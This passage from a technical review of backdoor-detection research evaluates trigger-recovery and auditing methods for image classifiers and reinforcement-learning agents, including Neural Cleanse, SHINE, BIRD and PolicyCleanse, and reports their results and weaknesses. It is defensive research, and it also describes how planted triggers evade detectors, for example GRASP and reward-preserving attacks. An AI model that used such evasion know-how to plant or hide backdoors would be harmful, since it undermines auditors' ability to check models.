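| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.70 | 82% | 91% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 68% | 9% |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.42 | 93% | 68% |

The team concluded that, of the seven methods, only LIME can highlight the whole trigger. LIME had the best restoration rate for 14 of the 18 classifiers with eight triggers, and its rate was at least 96% for 16 of the 18. It succeeded partly because it drew large boxes. For corner triggers that differed in shape, LIME restored the correct label every time, although its boxes' overlap with the trigger was only 0.17 or 0.18. If those boxes contained the whole trigger, they were nearly six times its size.

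Covering the whole trigger is a demanding standard, and the plain gradient did much better in this table than the overall verdict suggests. But its restoration rate ranged from 24% to 98% across the 18 classifiers with one trigger, and an auditor could not have predicted where in that range a new classifier would fall.

The same map can also score high on one measure and low on the other. If a few bright pixels are scattered across a patch, the box around them nearly matches the patch and the overlap is close to 1, although the correlation may be 0.30. If a map fills a patch in one corner perfectly but has one stray spot in the opposite corner, the correlation stays close to 1, but the box grows to cover almost the whole image and the overlap falls to about 0.08.

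Scoring alone probably does not explain why occlusion came first in one study and did so badly with large squares in the other. Lin and colleagues blame the fixed grid on which the occluding window moves, since a trigger at a random position may not line up with it. They also used default settings. Another possible reason is that when the window covers only part of a plain grey square, the rest can still set off the backdoor, so the output hardly changes and the map stays dark. A smiley face, by contrast, may stop working once its eyes are covered. The team did observe that a few leftover trigger pixels could preserve the wrong label.

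Neither experiment asked people to use the attribution maps, and a person who has the image can usually see a smiley face on a wallet without help. Forks on dinner tables would have been a more useful test of attribution, because they don't look out of place.

### Drawing a trigger for a thousand people

In the second part of their study, Casper and colleagues compared nine ways to synthesise a trigger without any triggered images:

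- *Feature visualisation*, in four versions. Two maximised the attacker's label and two maximised units inside the network. In each pair, one version built the image from waves (a Fourier representation) and the other used a small network that turns pixel positions into colours (a CPPN).
- *Adversarial patches*, which optimise a small patch to produce the attacker's label wherever it lands in a photograph.
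- *Robust feature-level adversaries*, in two versions, which do the same but require the patch to come from an image generator.
- *SNAFUE*, which takes patches from such a generator and looks for real photographs that affect the network similarly.
- *TABOR*, a form of trigger inversion, which looks for a small change that gives many different images the same label.

The team gave every method the label the attacker had chosen. For triggers that work on a single class, most methods also used images of that class. A real auditor would know neither the label nor the class, and might have to repeat the search for all 1,000 labels without knowing which visualisations to examine closely.

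The team generated 100 images per trigger with each method and kept the best ten. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from every method. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time on average. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from recognition. People did slightly better when they saw the images from all the methods together than with any single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method recovered the style triggers.

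SNAFUE, the two generator methods, and the CPPN visualisation of the attacker's label did best. The Fourier visualisation of the same label showed no clear success. Both visualisations maximise the same output, so how a method represents the image can determine whether a person recognises anything in it.

Visualising the label also worked better than visualising units inside the network. To choose those units, the team doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that raised the attacker's label most. They suggest that several units together may recognise the trigger, and that many of the selected units respond to largely unrelated things. An auditor who searches a network unit by unit would face both problems, and usually wouldn't know which label to use to select units.

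SNAFUE also found accidental triggers in an unmodified ResNet-18. Pasting a picture of a cat onto an image of an envelope made the network label the envelope as a carton, and pasting pictures of young children onto images of tandem bicycles made it label the bicycles as tricycles. The team searched 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confuses, with ten natural patches per pair, and 6.9% of the patches changed the label on at least half of the images. Among patches cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% did. Between unrelated classes, such as items of clothing and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 did. The method can therefore find failures that nobody planted, but mostly between classes that the network already tends to confuse.

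### The 2024 competition

The follow-up competition invited new methods for the same network. Yun and colleagues set a new record by fine-tuning an image generator and penalising patches that resemble the attacker's label. Reese and colleagues report FEUD, the runner-up, with results for each trigger. FEUD first optimises a patch for the attacker's label while keeping it unlike ordinary examples of that label. A captioning model then describes the patch, and an image generator redraws it to fit the description.

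With FEUD's images, 92% of participants recognised the clownfish, 88% the sandwich, 85% the fork and 82% the smiley face, but only 17% recognised the strawberry. The four style triggers averaged 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. Over all 12 triggers, FEUD averaged about 45%, below the earlier best of 49%, so only one entry beat that earlier result.

FEUD scored 3% for the apple, far worse than guessing. The caption described "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", so the images evidently steered people away from the answer. Redrawing an image to look more natural makes it easier to recognise but can also make an error look convincing. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered a method called Prototype Generation, kept their constraints weak to avoid pictures that look sensible but misrepresent the network.

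A second challenge came closer to an audit. The network had four more natural-object triggers that the organisers kept secret, and competitors had to name them without a list of options. The answers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' generator | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 |
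| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

This is the best evidence in the benchmark that an auditor can recover a trigger without a collection of triggered examples. These triggers were also weak, with success rates between 17.6% and 40%. But the competitors knew that the triggers existed, that they were everyday objects, and which labels they produced.

Both entries that named all four triggers also compared the tampered network with a normal one. One of them, TextCAVs, generates no images. It uses CLIP, a model that matches text with images, to convert words into directions in the classifier's activations, and measures how sensitive a label is to each word. It then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the tampered network is to them than the original. Casper and colleagues conclude that patch and natural-object triggers can now be discovered, but that style triggers are still hard to find.

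### Trigger inversion

Security researchers had been searching for triggers by optimisation for several years, mainly to detect backdoors. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, tries each label y in turn and looks for a pattern p and a mask m that give clean images that label:

minimise the average of L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), y ) + λ‖m‖₁ over clean images x

Here L measures how far the network's output f is from the label y. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1, and the image is unchanged where the mask is 0. The last term keeps the mask small. This method resembles feature visualisation, except that the optimised pattern has to work on many photographs at once.

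A backdoor gives the attacker's label a shortcut, so the mask for that label should be unusually small. Suppose the masks for seven labels have sizes 100, 95, 105, 110, 98, 102 and 20. Their median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. The last mask is 80 from the median, which is 16 times that distance. After the usual scaling, its anomaly index is about 11, and anything above 2 counts as suspicious. The auditor needs the weights and some clean images but no triggered ones.

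This reasoning fails for large triggers, because their masks are not unusually small. A large patch can also change the label without any backdoor, by hiding part of the object. TABOR adds penalties to keep the pattern compact and reduce false alarms. Its designers recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results for small triggers, then tuned TABOR for their own triggers without clear success. For style triggers, they let the change cover the whole image, which did not help either.

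Inversion can still work for detection despite TABOR's failure in the human study, because a detector only has to find a small pattern that works, even if it looks like noise to a person. In the TrojAI programme, the best detectors based on inversion reached AUROCs of 91% to 93% in the first four rounds with image classifiers. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. One later version, UNICORN, also searches for triggers that alter something other than a block of pixels. The triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average across eight kinds of attack, though this does not show that a person would recognise them.

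Accidental triggers cause false alarms because they too can have small masks. A filter called Ex-Ray discards a pattern if it only reproduces the natural differences between two classes, and it improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41%. An attacker can also evade the search with a technique called GRASP, which changes how the network responds near the trigger so that following the gradient no longer leads there.

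### Heat maps for labels the network did not choose

Two detectors compute attributions on clean images for every label, not only the predicted one, because the attacker's label may stand out.

In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) compute a gradient saliency map for each label on several clean images. They expect the map for the attacker's label to be small and compact, and to stay the same from one image to the next. They combine measures of these three properties and apply the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse. They compare the two methods on classifiers for 43 kinds of traffic sign, using square triggers of five sizes and four backdoored networks per size.

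| Trigger width | Anomaly index, Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, NeuronInspect |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| 6 pixels | 2.43 to 2.82 | 3.04 to 3.21 |
| 8 pixels | 2.59 to 2.97 | 3.75 to 4.03 |
| 10 pixels | 2.11 to 2.88 | 3.79 to 4.02 |
| 12 pixels | 1.77 to 2.44 | 3.67 to 3.80 |
| 14 pixels | 1.42 to 1.89 | 3.54 to 3.66 |

NeuronInspect identified only the attacker's label in all 20 networks. Neural Cleanse did so in 11 and missed every 14-pixel trigger. NeuronInspect was also about ten times faster. It narrowly detected a faint pattern spread over the whole image, with an index of 2.24.

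These results are further evidence that clean images can carry a trace of a trigger, but the test favoured the method because each trigger sat in a fixed corner, which keeps the heat map the same across images. In the ablation test, neither compactness nor small size exposed the backdoor when used alone, and consistency alone found the right label along with two wrong ones. A patch that can appear anywhere, like those in the 12-trigger benchmark, would have no fixed place for the map to mark. Huang and colleagues also weighted the three measures differently on different datasets, and the table includes only one clean network, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

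The method in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* does not need the trigger to be in a fixed position, because it activates suspicious units in the second-to-last layer instead of marking pixels. A second network uses the resulting drops in accuracy to predict whether the classifier has a backdoor. The method's AUROC was 95% on digit classifiers. On three increasingly varied collections of TrojAI models, it was 89%, 75% and 72%, while Neural Cleanse scored between 50% and 63%.

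Although the second network learned from hundreds of classifiers already labelled as clean or backdoored, how well it detected backdoors depended heavily on the attack. In the second TrojAI collection, the AUROC was 95% when the trigger worked on every class but 55%, close to chance, when it worked on only one. It was 83% for patches and 65% for colour filters, which change the whole image. Classifiers with triggers on at least 29% of their training images were also easier to detect (78%) than the rest (62%). The green star on a wallet, which works on one class and appeared in a tiny share of the training images, would probably be among the hardest cases.

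### Actions have many ordinary causes

Nobody in these experiments searched for a trigger in a policy, which is probably harder. Tagade and Rumbelow noticed that maximising a label's score tended to show the strong natural features of the class and obscure subtler ones, such as a trigger. They changed their objective to reduce this problem, but it was still visible in their images. It is likely to be worse for an action in a game. The label "bullfrog" has one main ordinary cause, but a CoinRun agent may jump because of a buzzsaw, an enemy, a box or a chasm, so a search for inputs that favour jumping can find any of these instead of a trigger.

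The winning generator and FEUD both filtered out ordinary causes of the attacker's label by penalising images that resembled that class. This works because a class of photographs has a typical appearance. A policy's action, such as "jump", has no typical appearance to penalise, so an auditor would have to list the ordinary reasons for jumping and exclude each one.

Trigger inversion would also lose its main clue. A small patch that makes a classifier label every photograph a goose is suspicious, but one that makes an agent jump may be an enemy, since small changes to the screen are supposed to change the action. The outlier test also has fewer outputs to compare, because CoinRun has nine actions and ImageNet has 1,000 labels. Neural Cleanse scored no better than chance on TrojAI's first collection, whose classifiers had only five classes, and the counterfactual-attribution team blamed this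 small number.

A policy's backdoor may not have a target action. Ashcraft and Karra's agent walks into the lava using the same moves that normally take it to the goal, so no single action corresponds to the attacker's label. *Plan2Cleanse* avoids this problem by searching for sequences that lower the expected return.

The competition suggests that comparing the suspect policy with a normal one might help to remove the ordinary causes. The toy policy with three inputs had the score 2a − b − 20·max(0, c − 0.8), and a version without the backdoor would have the score 2a − b. If the auditor searches for inputs on which the two scores differ most, a and b cancel and only the trigger term remains. As before, a search that starts from a clean input would have no gradient to follow. Two real agents also differ for harmless reasons, so the search might stop at the first state in which one prefers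 to jump early and the other late.

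## SHINE: recovering a trigger from failed episodes

Finding a trigger is easier if the auditor has recordings of the agent failing because of it. SHINE (Yuan et al., 2024) starts from such recordings and is the most direct use of key-feature methods against planted triggers in agents. It picks out the time steps that best account for the failures, then identifies the suspected trigger as the few features that account for the agent's actions at those steps.

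To use SHINE, the auditor needs the agent's weights and access to the environment where it operates, with the trigger sometimes present. The auditor doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, when it appears, or whether one exists. SHINE also doesn't need a clean environment, which several other defences for agents require.

### Finding the decisive time steps

SHINE runs the agent for many episodes and records the states, actions and results. It passes the recordings to *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an existing explanation method designed to find the time steps that matter most to an episode's result. *EDGE* doesn't need the agent's network, only the recordings.

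EDGE trains a model to predict the final reward. A recurrent network first summarises the episode up to each time step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns each summary into a number fₜ. It takes account of similarities between time steps and between whole episodes. The last part of the model is a weighted sum:

predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

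The time steps with the largest weights are critical. The basic version of EDGE uses the same weights for every episode, but SHINE uses a version in which they vary, because a trigger can appear at different times in different episodes.

To test the choice of steps, Guo and colleagues found the 30 time steps that were most often critical in Pong and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in new games. Its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when four other methods chose the steps.

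Another EDGE experiment involved something close to an accidental trigger. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker. An attacker had trained the blocker to fall on purpose, which somehow makes the runner fall too. In a losing episode, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps with these odd movements. When the team hid the blocker from the runner at the critical steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points. The team already knew that the blocker was hostile, but EDGE located the steps that mattered.

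However, EDGE finds steps that predict the result, which may not be the steps that caused it. In an ordinary lost game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. If a trigger had pulled the paddle out of position earlier, the miss might still have been the better predictor, and SHINE would then search the wrong frames. An auditor can check a suspected step by replaying the episode up to that point and changing the action. If the agent then wins, the original action contributed to the loss.

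### One mask for all the steps

Let D be the set of selected states s, each with the action a that the agent took. SHINE looks for a mask m with one entry for each feature of the state, such as a pixel. An entry of 1 keeps the feature and an entry of 0 hides it. The entry for feature j is 1 with probability θⱼ, and training adjusts these probabilities to

maximise the average of log π(a | s ⊙ m) over D, minus λR(θ)

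Here π(a | s ⊙ m) is the probability that the agent takes its original action when it sees only the kept features. R(θ) is a penalty that grows as the mask keeps more features. Mask values that jump between 0 and 1 give no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

VisionMask has a similar aim but produces a new mask for every frame. SHINE learns a single mask for all the selected frames, which favours whatever they have in common, such as a fixed patch in the corner, over the moving ball and paddles.

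Suppose the toy policy with three inputs now chooses at random, going left with probability 1/(1 + eᶠ), where f = 2a − b − 20·max(0, c − 0.8) as before. It went left on the triggered input (1, 0.5, 1). Hiding all three inputs makes f zero and the probability of left 50%. Keeping only c raises the probability to 98.2%, and keeping b as well raises it to 98.9%. With a penalty of 0.1 for each input kept, the gain from adding b is smaller than the penalty, so the best mask keeps only c.

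SHINE then estimates the trigger by averaging the kept features over the selected steps. If the trigger is a sequence of opponent moves, SHINE finds a continuous run of suspicious steps in each episode and averages these runs step by step across episodes. This works in the simulated-robot games because the numbers that describe the opponent are always in the same positions in the state.

### Recovery scores

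Yuan and colleagues planted a 3 × 3 patch in agents for three Atari games and a somewhat larger trigger in agents for SMAC, a set of cooperative StarCraft battles. In three two-player games from the physics simulator MuJoCo, the trigger was an opponent standing still for a few time steps.

The SHINE paper scores recovery with F1, which combines precision (the share of the recovered trigger that belongs to the real one) and recall (the share of the real trigger that the method recovered). A perfect score is 1. The table compares SHINE with three methods designed for classifiers, including Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method.

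| Method | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | SMAC | Three MuJoCo games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.217 | 0.045 | not applicable |
| STRIP | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.811 | not applicable |
| FeatureRE | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.896 | not applicable |
| SHINE | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.930 to 0.981 |

These scores are excellent, and they held up for other shapes in Pong, where F1 stayed between 0.959 and 0.998 for blocks, crosses and equals signs of up to 6 × 6 pixels. Yuan and colleagues call the fidelity of all the baselines limited, but that is a harsh description of FeatureRE. If every pixel counts equally, a method that recovers all nine pixels of a patch and adds one wrong pixel has an F1 of 0.947.

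### Retraining the agent

After estimating the trigger, SHINE retrains the agent to act sensibly when the trigger is present. It compares the masked region of each state with the estimate to classify the state as clean or triggered. The retraining raises the agent's return in the environment with triggers while limiting how much its action probabilities can change on clean states. Yuan and colleagues prove that this limit also bounds the change in the agent's return in a clean environment.

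The table gives average scores in Pong over 1,000 rounds.

| Retraining | With triggers | Without triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.010 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary retraining, no trigger estimate | 0.032 | 0.286 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.102 | 0.136 |
| FeatureRE | 0.124 | 0.293 |
| STRIP | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| SHINE | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| SHINE without the EDGE step | 0.109 | −0.023 |

An agent that never had a backdoor scored 0.816 and 0.778 in the same two environments, so SHINE repaired most of the damage. The last row is the most informative for an auditor because it shows that SHINE nearly stopped working when it learned the mask from all the recorded states instead of just the critical ones.

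Yuan and colleagues attribute the other methods' weak results to poor trigger recovery, but the scores don't fully support this. FeatureRE recovered the Pong trigger better than STRIP did but produced a much worse agent. SHINE also looks best in Pong. In Space Invaders, ordinary retraining raised the agent's score with triggers present from 108 to 639, and SHINE raised it to 833.

Other researchers have had mixed results with SHINE. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's official Atari code did not reach the published performance, even after several emails with SHINE's first author. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests, which use a different scale, SHINE raised a backdoored Pong agent's score with triggers from 2.1 to 17.9, above the 16.9 that the same agent had scored without triggers.

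SHINE does not detect whether an agent has a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying it to any agent without checking first, because it hardly changed the scores of normal agents. This is convenient for someone who wants a safe agent, but an auditor who wants to know whether anyone tampered with the agent still has to judge whether the recovered pattern is a trigger or an ordinary cause of failure.

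### What SHINE assumes about the trigger

Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker planted a single backdoor and that a visual trigger has a fixed shape and position. Their mask is shared across states, so it cannot follow a moving patch. They tried to plant a moving patch in Pong, but the attack mostly failed, lowering the agent's score by 30.3% in one version and 1.2% in another. If someone makes such an attack work, they propose learning a separate mask for each state. The lava crosses in the TrojAI grid worlds, where the lava was in random places, suggest that such attacks can work, at least in simpler environments.

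The trigger also has to be small. To avoid false alarms, SHINE discards any visual pattern that covers more than a set share of the features, for instance 5%, which would rule out a change to the brightness of the whole screen.

Most importantly, SHINE needs the trigger to cause failures. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attack that does not greatly reduce the agent's reward is unsuccessful and not worth much effort to defend against. But *BehaviorGuard* tested SHINE on attacks that keep rewards closer to normal. On a scale where 1 means a full return to clean performance, SHINE scored 1.07 on standard attacks and 0.72 on these. It scored 0.88 and 0.84 on triggers spread over several time steps.

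Finally, SHINE needs failures that have already been recorded. Yuan and colleagues call it a "postmortem" defence, since it can only begin after the trigger has done some harm. They defend this on the grounds that a trustworthy clean environment is hard to build for something like a self-driving car, but they accept that in extremely critical applications even the first failure can do serious harm. Guo and Huang add that SHINE cannot stop a failure in progress, because it needs a complete episode to identify the triggered steps.

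### How many failures an auditor needs

SHINE needs few failed episodes. With 100 failed and 900 successful episodes of Pong, its F1 was 0.998. With 20 failed and 180 successful episodes, its F1 was 0.978, and the retrained agent scored 0.698 with triggers. Yuan and colleagues report that the method also works when the trigger appears at only 10% of time steps, which they describe as very infrequent.

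A rate of 10% per step is extremely high for a hidden trigger. At that rate, a 50-step episode has a 99.5% chance of containing the trigger at least once, so nearly all the recorded failures must have contained it, whatever their cause.

Suppose instead that the trigger appears at one step in a million and that an episode has 1,000 steps. By the formula used earlier for sampled CoinRun frames, about one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger. Collecting 20 failed episodes that contain it therefore takes about 20,000 runs, even if the trigger always causes a failure. If the agent also fails one run in 200 for ordinary reasons, as the CoinRun agent did, those runs include about 100 other failures. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

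| Trigger appears at | Episodes that contain it | Runs needed for 20 | Ordinary failures in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 10 | almost all | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 9.5% | 210 | 1 |
| 1 step in 1 million | 0.1% | 20,000 | 100 |
| 1 step in 100 million | 0.001% | 2 million | 10,000 |

Running 20,000 episodes is practical in a simulator. *BehaviorGuard* ran 10,000 for SHINE's first stage, and the whole procedure took under seven hours. That many runs would be much harder with a real car or robot. The simulator must also contain the trigger.

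The ordinary failures are a more serious problem than the number of runs. In the third row, only one failure in six comes from the trigger. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may have other causes, and they argue that the penalty on kept features will leave only the trigger. The toy policy shows that this can go wrong. Add five ordinary failures for each triggered one, and suppose that in all of them the agent wrongly went left on the input (0, 1, 0.2), where b is high and c is harmless. Take one step from each failure, and assume that EDGE always picks the right one. The average log-probability of the agent's actions, before any penalty, is then:

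| Inputs kept | Triggered failures only | One triggered failure to five ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| b | −0.474 | −0.340 |
| c | −0.018 | −0.581 |
| b and c | −0.011 | −0.263 |

With the same penalty of 0.1 per input, the best mask for the triggered failures keeps c, but the best mask for the mixture keeps only b. Adding c to the mixture's mask would improve the average by 0.077, less than the penalty, so the auditor would recover an ordinary weakness and miss the trigger.

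This example is deliberately unfavourable because all the ordinary failures have the same cause. If they had many causes, no single feature would explain most of them, and the trigger would stand out better. The auditor could also sort the failures into groups before learning a mask for each group. EDGE measures how similar episodes are, and Guo and colleagues suggest using this to find clusters. Yuan and colleagues did not test SHINE on failures that lacked the trigger, so it is unknown whether such sorting would separate 20 triggered failures from 100 others.

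The ordinary failure rate therefore matters as much as the rarity of the trigger. If an agent almost never fails for other reasons, even a few unexplained failures are a good sample of triggered episodes. An attacker who keeps the trigger on screen for many steps to ensure a failure can also make the auditor's work easier, because each failed episode then contains many triggered frames.

### Another way to find critical steps

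SHINE could use a different method in place of EDGE. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find critical steps by experiment instead of by prediction. They train a second network that watches the agent and decides at each time step whether to replace its action with a random one. The second network has to randomise as many actions as it can while keeping the average return close to the original:

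minimise |average return with some random actions − original average return|

The steps it leaves unchanged are the critical ones. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball is moving towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two methods based on value functions in ten games, from Pong to StarCraft II. Their fidelity test replays an episode up to the steps that a method marks as critical, makes the agent act at random during those steps, and then lets it finish normally. The more the result changes for a given number of steps, the higher the score. StateMask scored highest in all ten games. Its advantage over EDGE was especially large in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, which they attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

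Nobody in that study looked for a backdoor, and StateMask would probably struggle to find a rare one. A random action at a triggered step might save the agent from failing and so change the return, so in principle the second network should not randomise that step. But if only one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, saving all of those episodes raises the agent's success rate by just 0.1 percentage points. In the ten games, the random actions changed the mean return by 5.17% on average and by up to 14.98%, so an effect this small would be too small to detect. Cheng and colleagues also warn that good and bad effects at different steps can cancel out. The second network could therefore randomise the triggered steps while the rescued episodes offset a few extra losses elsewhere, and the auditor would see those steps marked as unimportant.

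## Searching for triggers in a clean environment and monitoring activations

SHINE needs recordings of failures. An auditor with only a clean environment can instead search for an input that makes the agent fail, or learn the agent's normal behaviour and monitor for departures from it after deployment. Attribution should be compared with these alternatives. The TrojAI detector recognised tampered agents from gradients on clean states, but it had to be trained on agents already known to be tampered or normal. Vyas and colleagues consider this requirement impractical for most users, since the TrojAI challenge supplied 300 agents for training and testing. None of the methods below needs such a collection.

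| Method | Audit task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Detection, with a substitute trigger | Policy, value function, clean environment |
| PolicyCleanse | Detection, with a substitute trigger | A game in which the auditor controls the opponent |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | Detection, with a substitute trigger | A simulator that can restart from any state |
| Activation monitor | Flagging episodes | Weights and clean episodes |
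| PolicyGuard | Flagging time steps | Recordings of clean play |
| *BehaviorGuard* | Flagging time steps and episodes | Action probabilities from clean play |

### BIRD: searching for what the agent overvalues

BIRD makes use of the high value that an attacker's rewards usually teach a backdoored agent to assign to triggered states. It adds a perturbation Δ to the states s that the agent visits in the clean environment and tries to

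maximise the average of Q(s + Δ, a) − λ₁R₁(Δ) − λ₂R₂(Δ)

where a is the action that the policy chooses when it sees s + Δ. R₁ grows with the total size of the perturbation. R₂ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours a compact patch over scattered dots.

BIRD and feature visualisation both hold the network fixed and optimise an input. Feature visualisation usually builds a whole image that strongly activates one unit or output, while BIRD keeps the real frames and searches for a small addition that works on many of them, much as trigger inversion does for classifiers. Leaving the rest of the screen unchanged avoids the clouds of colour that appeared on CoinRun.

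BIRD also samples perturbations at random and gradually shifts its sampling towards those that score well, so it can cross flat regions where a gradient search would stop. Random samples would soon activate the toy policy's hidden unit, but would almost never activate a trigger that needed ten bright pixels at once. Yet BIRD worked on agents with 3 × 3 patch triggers, so those agents presumably respond to partial patches too.

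The larger difference is what happens after the search. A person has to interpret a feature visualisation, whereas BIRD tests its pattern by letting the agent play with the pattern on screen. Its detection measure is

φ = (average return with Δ − average return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return

and it reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. If returns in a game can differ by at most 620 points and the pattern lowers an agent's average from 600 to 30, φ is −570/620 = −0.92, and BIRD reports a backdoor.

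Chen and colleagues expect the pattern to help a normal agent or leave it unaffected, because nobody has corrupted its value function. But in the Atari tests, the pattern changes only what the agent sees, so a drawn-on reward could raise the estimated value and mislead a normal agent. The strict threshold limits such false alarms, because an agent must lose nearly everything to be flagged.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine scenarios, each with five backdoored and five normal policies. The table gives F1 scores for detecting the backdoored policies in three of the scenarios. The last column shows the scores when the criterion is the size of the pattern, as in Neural Cleanse.

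| Scenario | F1 from the drop in return | F1 from pattern size |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft battles | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

The Q*bert score matches five correct reports and one false alarm. The You-Shall-Not-Pass score is poor, because reporting all ten policies without any test would also give 0.667. The last column is also hard to believe. Chen and colleagues write that they tuned the size threshold carefully and chose the best result, but a threshold loose enough to report every policy would have beaten all three figures in that column.

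The pattern BIRD restores can set off a backdoor without being the planted trigger. When Chen and colleagues retrained the StarCraft agents to cope with the restored pattern, the agents still won only 6.7% of battles with the real trigger present. The win rate rose to 90.7% when they also reset the neurons that responded most strongly to the restored pattern. The restored pattern and the real trigger evidently act through some of the same neurons, but an auditor who described the restored pattern as the attacker's trigger could be wrong.

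BIRD assumes that the trigger is small and compact, that the value function assigns it too high a value, and that it almost completely ruins the agent's performance. It could find an accidental trigger that meets these conditions. The CoinRun agent had two brief misperceptions, a false coin that raised the value and a false buzzsaw that lowered it. BIRD's search would move towards the false coin and away from the false buzzsaw.

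### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

If the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's movements, the auditor has to have an opponent perform them in the game. PolicyCleanse freezes the suspect agent and uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. The opponent's reward is the negative of the suspect's. The method doesn't need the suspect's weights or value function.

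The opponent moves for 10 steps in games between humanoids, or 40 in a race between four-legged "ants". It then has to stay still for 50 steps while the method adds up the suspect's rewards. This pause distinguishes a backdoor from ordinary defeat, because a normal agent should do well against a motionless opponent, while a triggered one keeps failing. The method detects a trigger if a suspect humanoid falls, or if a suspect ant's total reward is far below the usual range against a motionless opponent.

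Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents for each game and type of agent. Across 500 random environments, the trained opponent found a trigger in at least 11.6% of the environments for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. It found none in normal agents. One success is enough to detect a backdoor, even if these rates look low. The table applies the formula for sampled CoinRun frames to independent attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

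| Attempts | Ant, p = 11.6% | Humanoid, p = 36.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 46.0% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 99.99% |
| 40 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Repetition will not expose a backdoor that cannot fire from any of the starting positions. In practice, Guo and colleagues needed far fewer attempts than the table suggests. A single random environment exposed about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the four games, and three environments exposed all of them.

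Repeating the search also makes false alarms more likely. If each attempt wrongly found a trigger in 1% of normal agents, 40 attempts would flag a third of them, though the experiments showed no sign of this problem. Computing time is a more immediate constraint. A run of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on one graphics card, so 40 runs would take about ten days in sequence, although an auditor can run them in parallel.

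PolicyCleanse is less suited to accidental weaknesses. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an attacker's blocker can make a normal runner fall by falling over itself, as the EDGE experiment showed. PolicyCleanse found nothing in normal agents in that game, perhaps because its opponent can act for only 10 steps. PolicyCleanse would probably miss a weakness that needs continuous pressure. Guo and colleagues also found that it can miss backdoored agents whose performance declines slowly.

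In the wrestling game Sumo, by contrast, backdoored agents often failed in response to any unfamiliar movement, including those of an untrained opponent. Guo and colleagues suspect that these agents had overfitted to normal opponents. The search therefore detected that something was wrong, but the movements it found could have little to do with the planted trigger.

### *Plan2Cleanse*: searching a tree of actions

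*Plan2Cleanse* looks for the same kind of trigger without training an opponent. It builds a tree in which each node is a game state and each branch is an action by the opponent. In every round, it follows a promising branch, tries a new action, and simulates what happens next. It then updates the score of the actions that led there:

score(s, a) ← loss to the suspect now + γ × best score available from the next state

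Robot actions are continuous, so the method cannot try them all. It sometimes picks a new action from anywhere in the range and otherwise picks one close to the action that has hurt the suspect's performance most so far. The method needs no weights or gradients, but it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try different actions from there.

The experiments used ten backdoored policies per environment, 500 random starts, and up to 1,000 episodes per start. The environments were the ant and humanoid races and a simulated mobile network, where the suspect policy assigns phones to base stations and one phone can send misleading signal measurements. The network's backdoors differed in how reliably they responded to their triggers. The table gives the percentage of starts from which each method found a trigger.

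| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high response | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 58.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5 | 60.9 | 94.9 | 48.4 | 12.1 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 94.6 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |

Random actions did as well as PolicyCleanse on ants, so the ant triggers were easy to set off by accident. PolicyCleanse's success there is therefore weak evidence that it can find rare triggers. The humanoid and minimal-response results are more impressive. PolicyCleanse also found no triggers in normal models, and it still worked when the only reward came at the end of the game.

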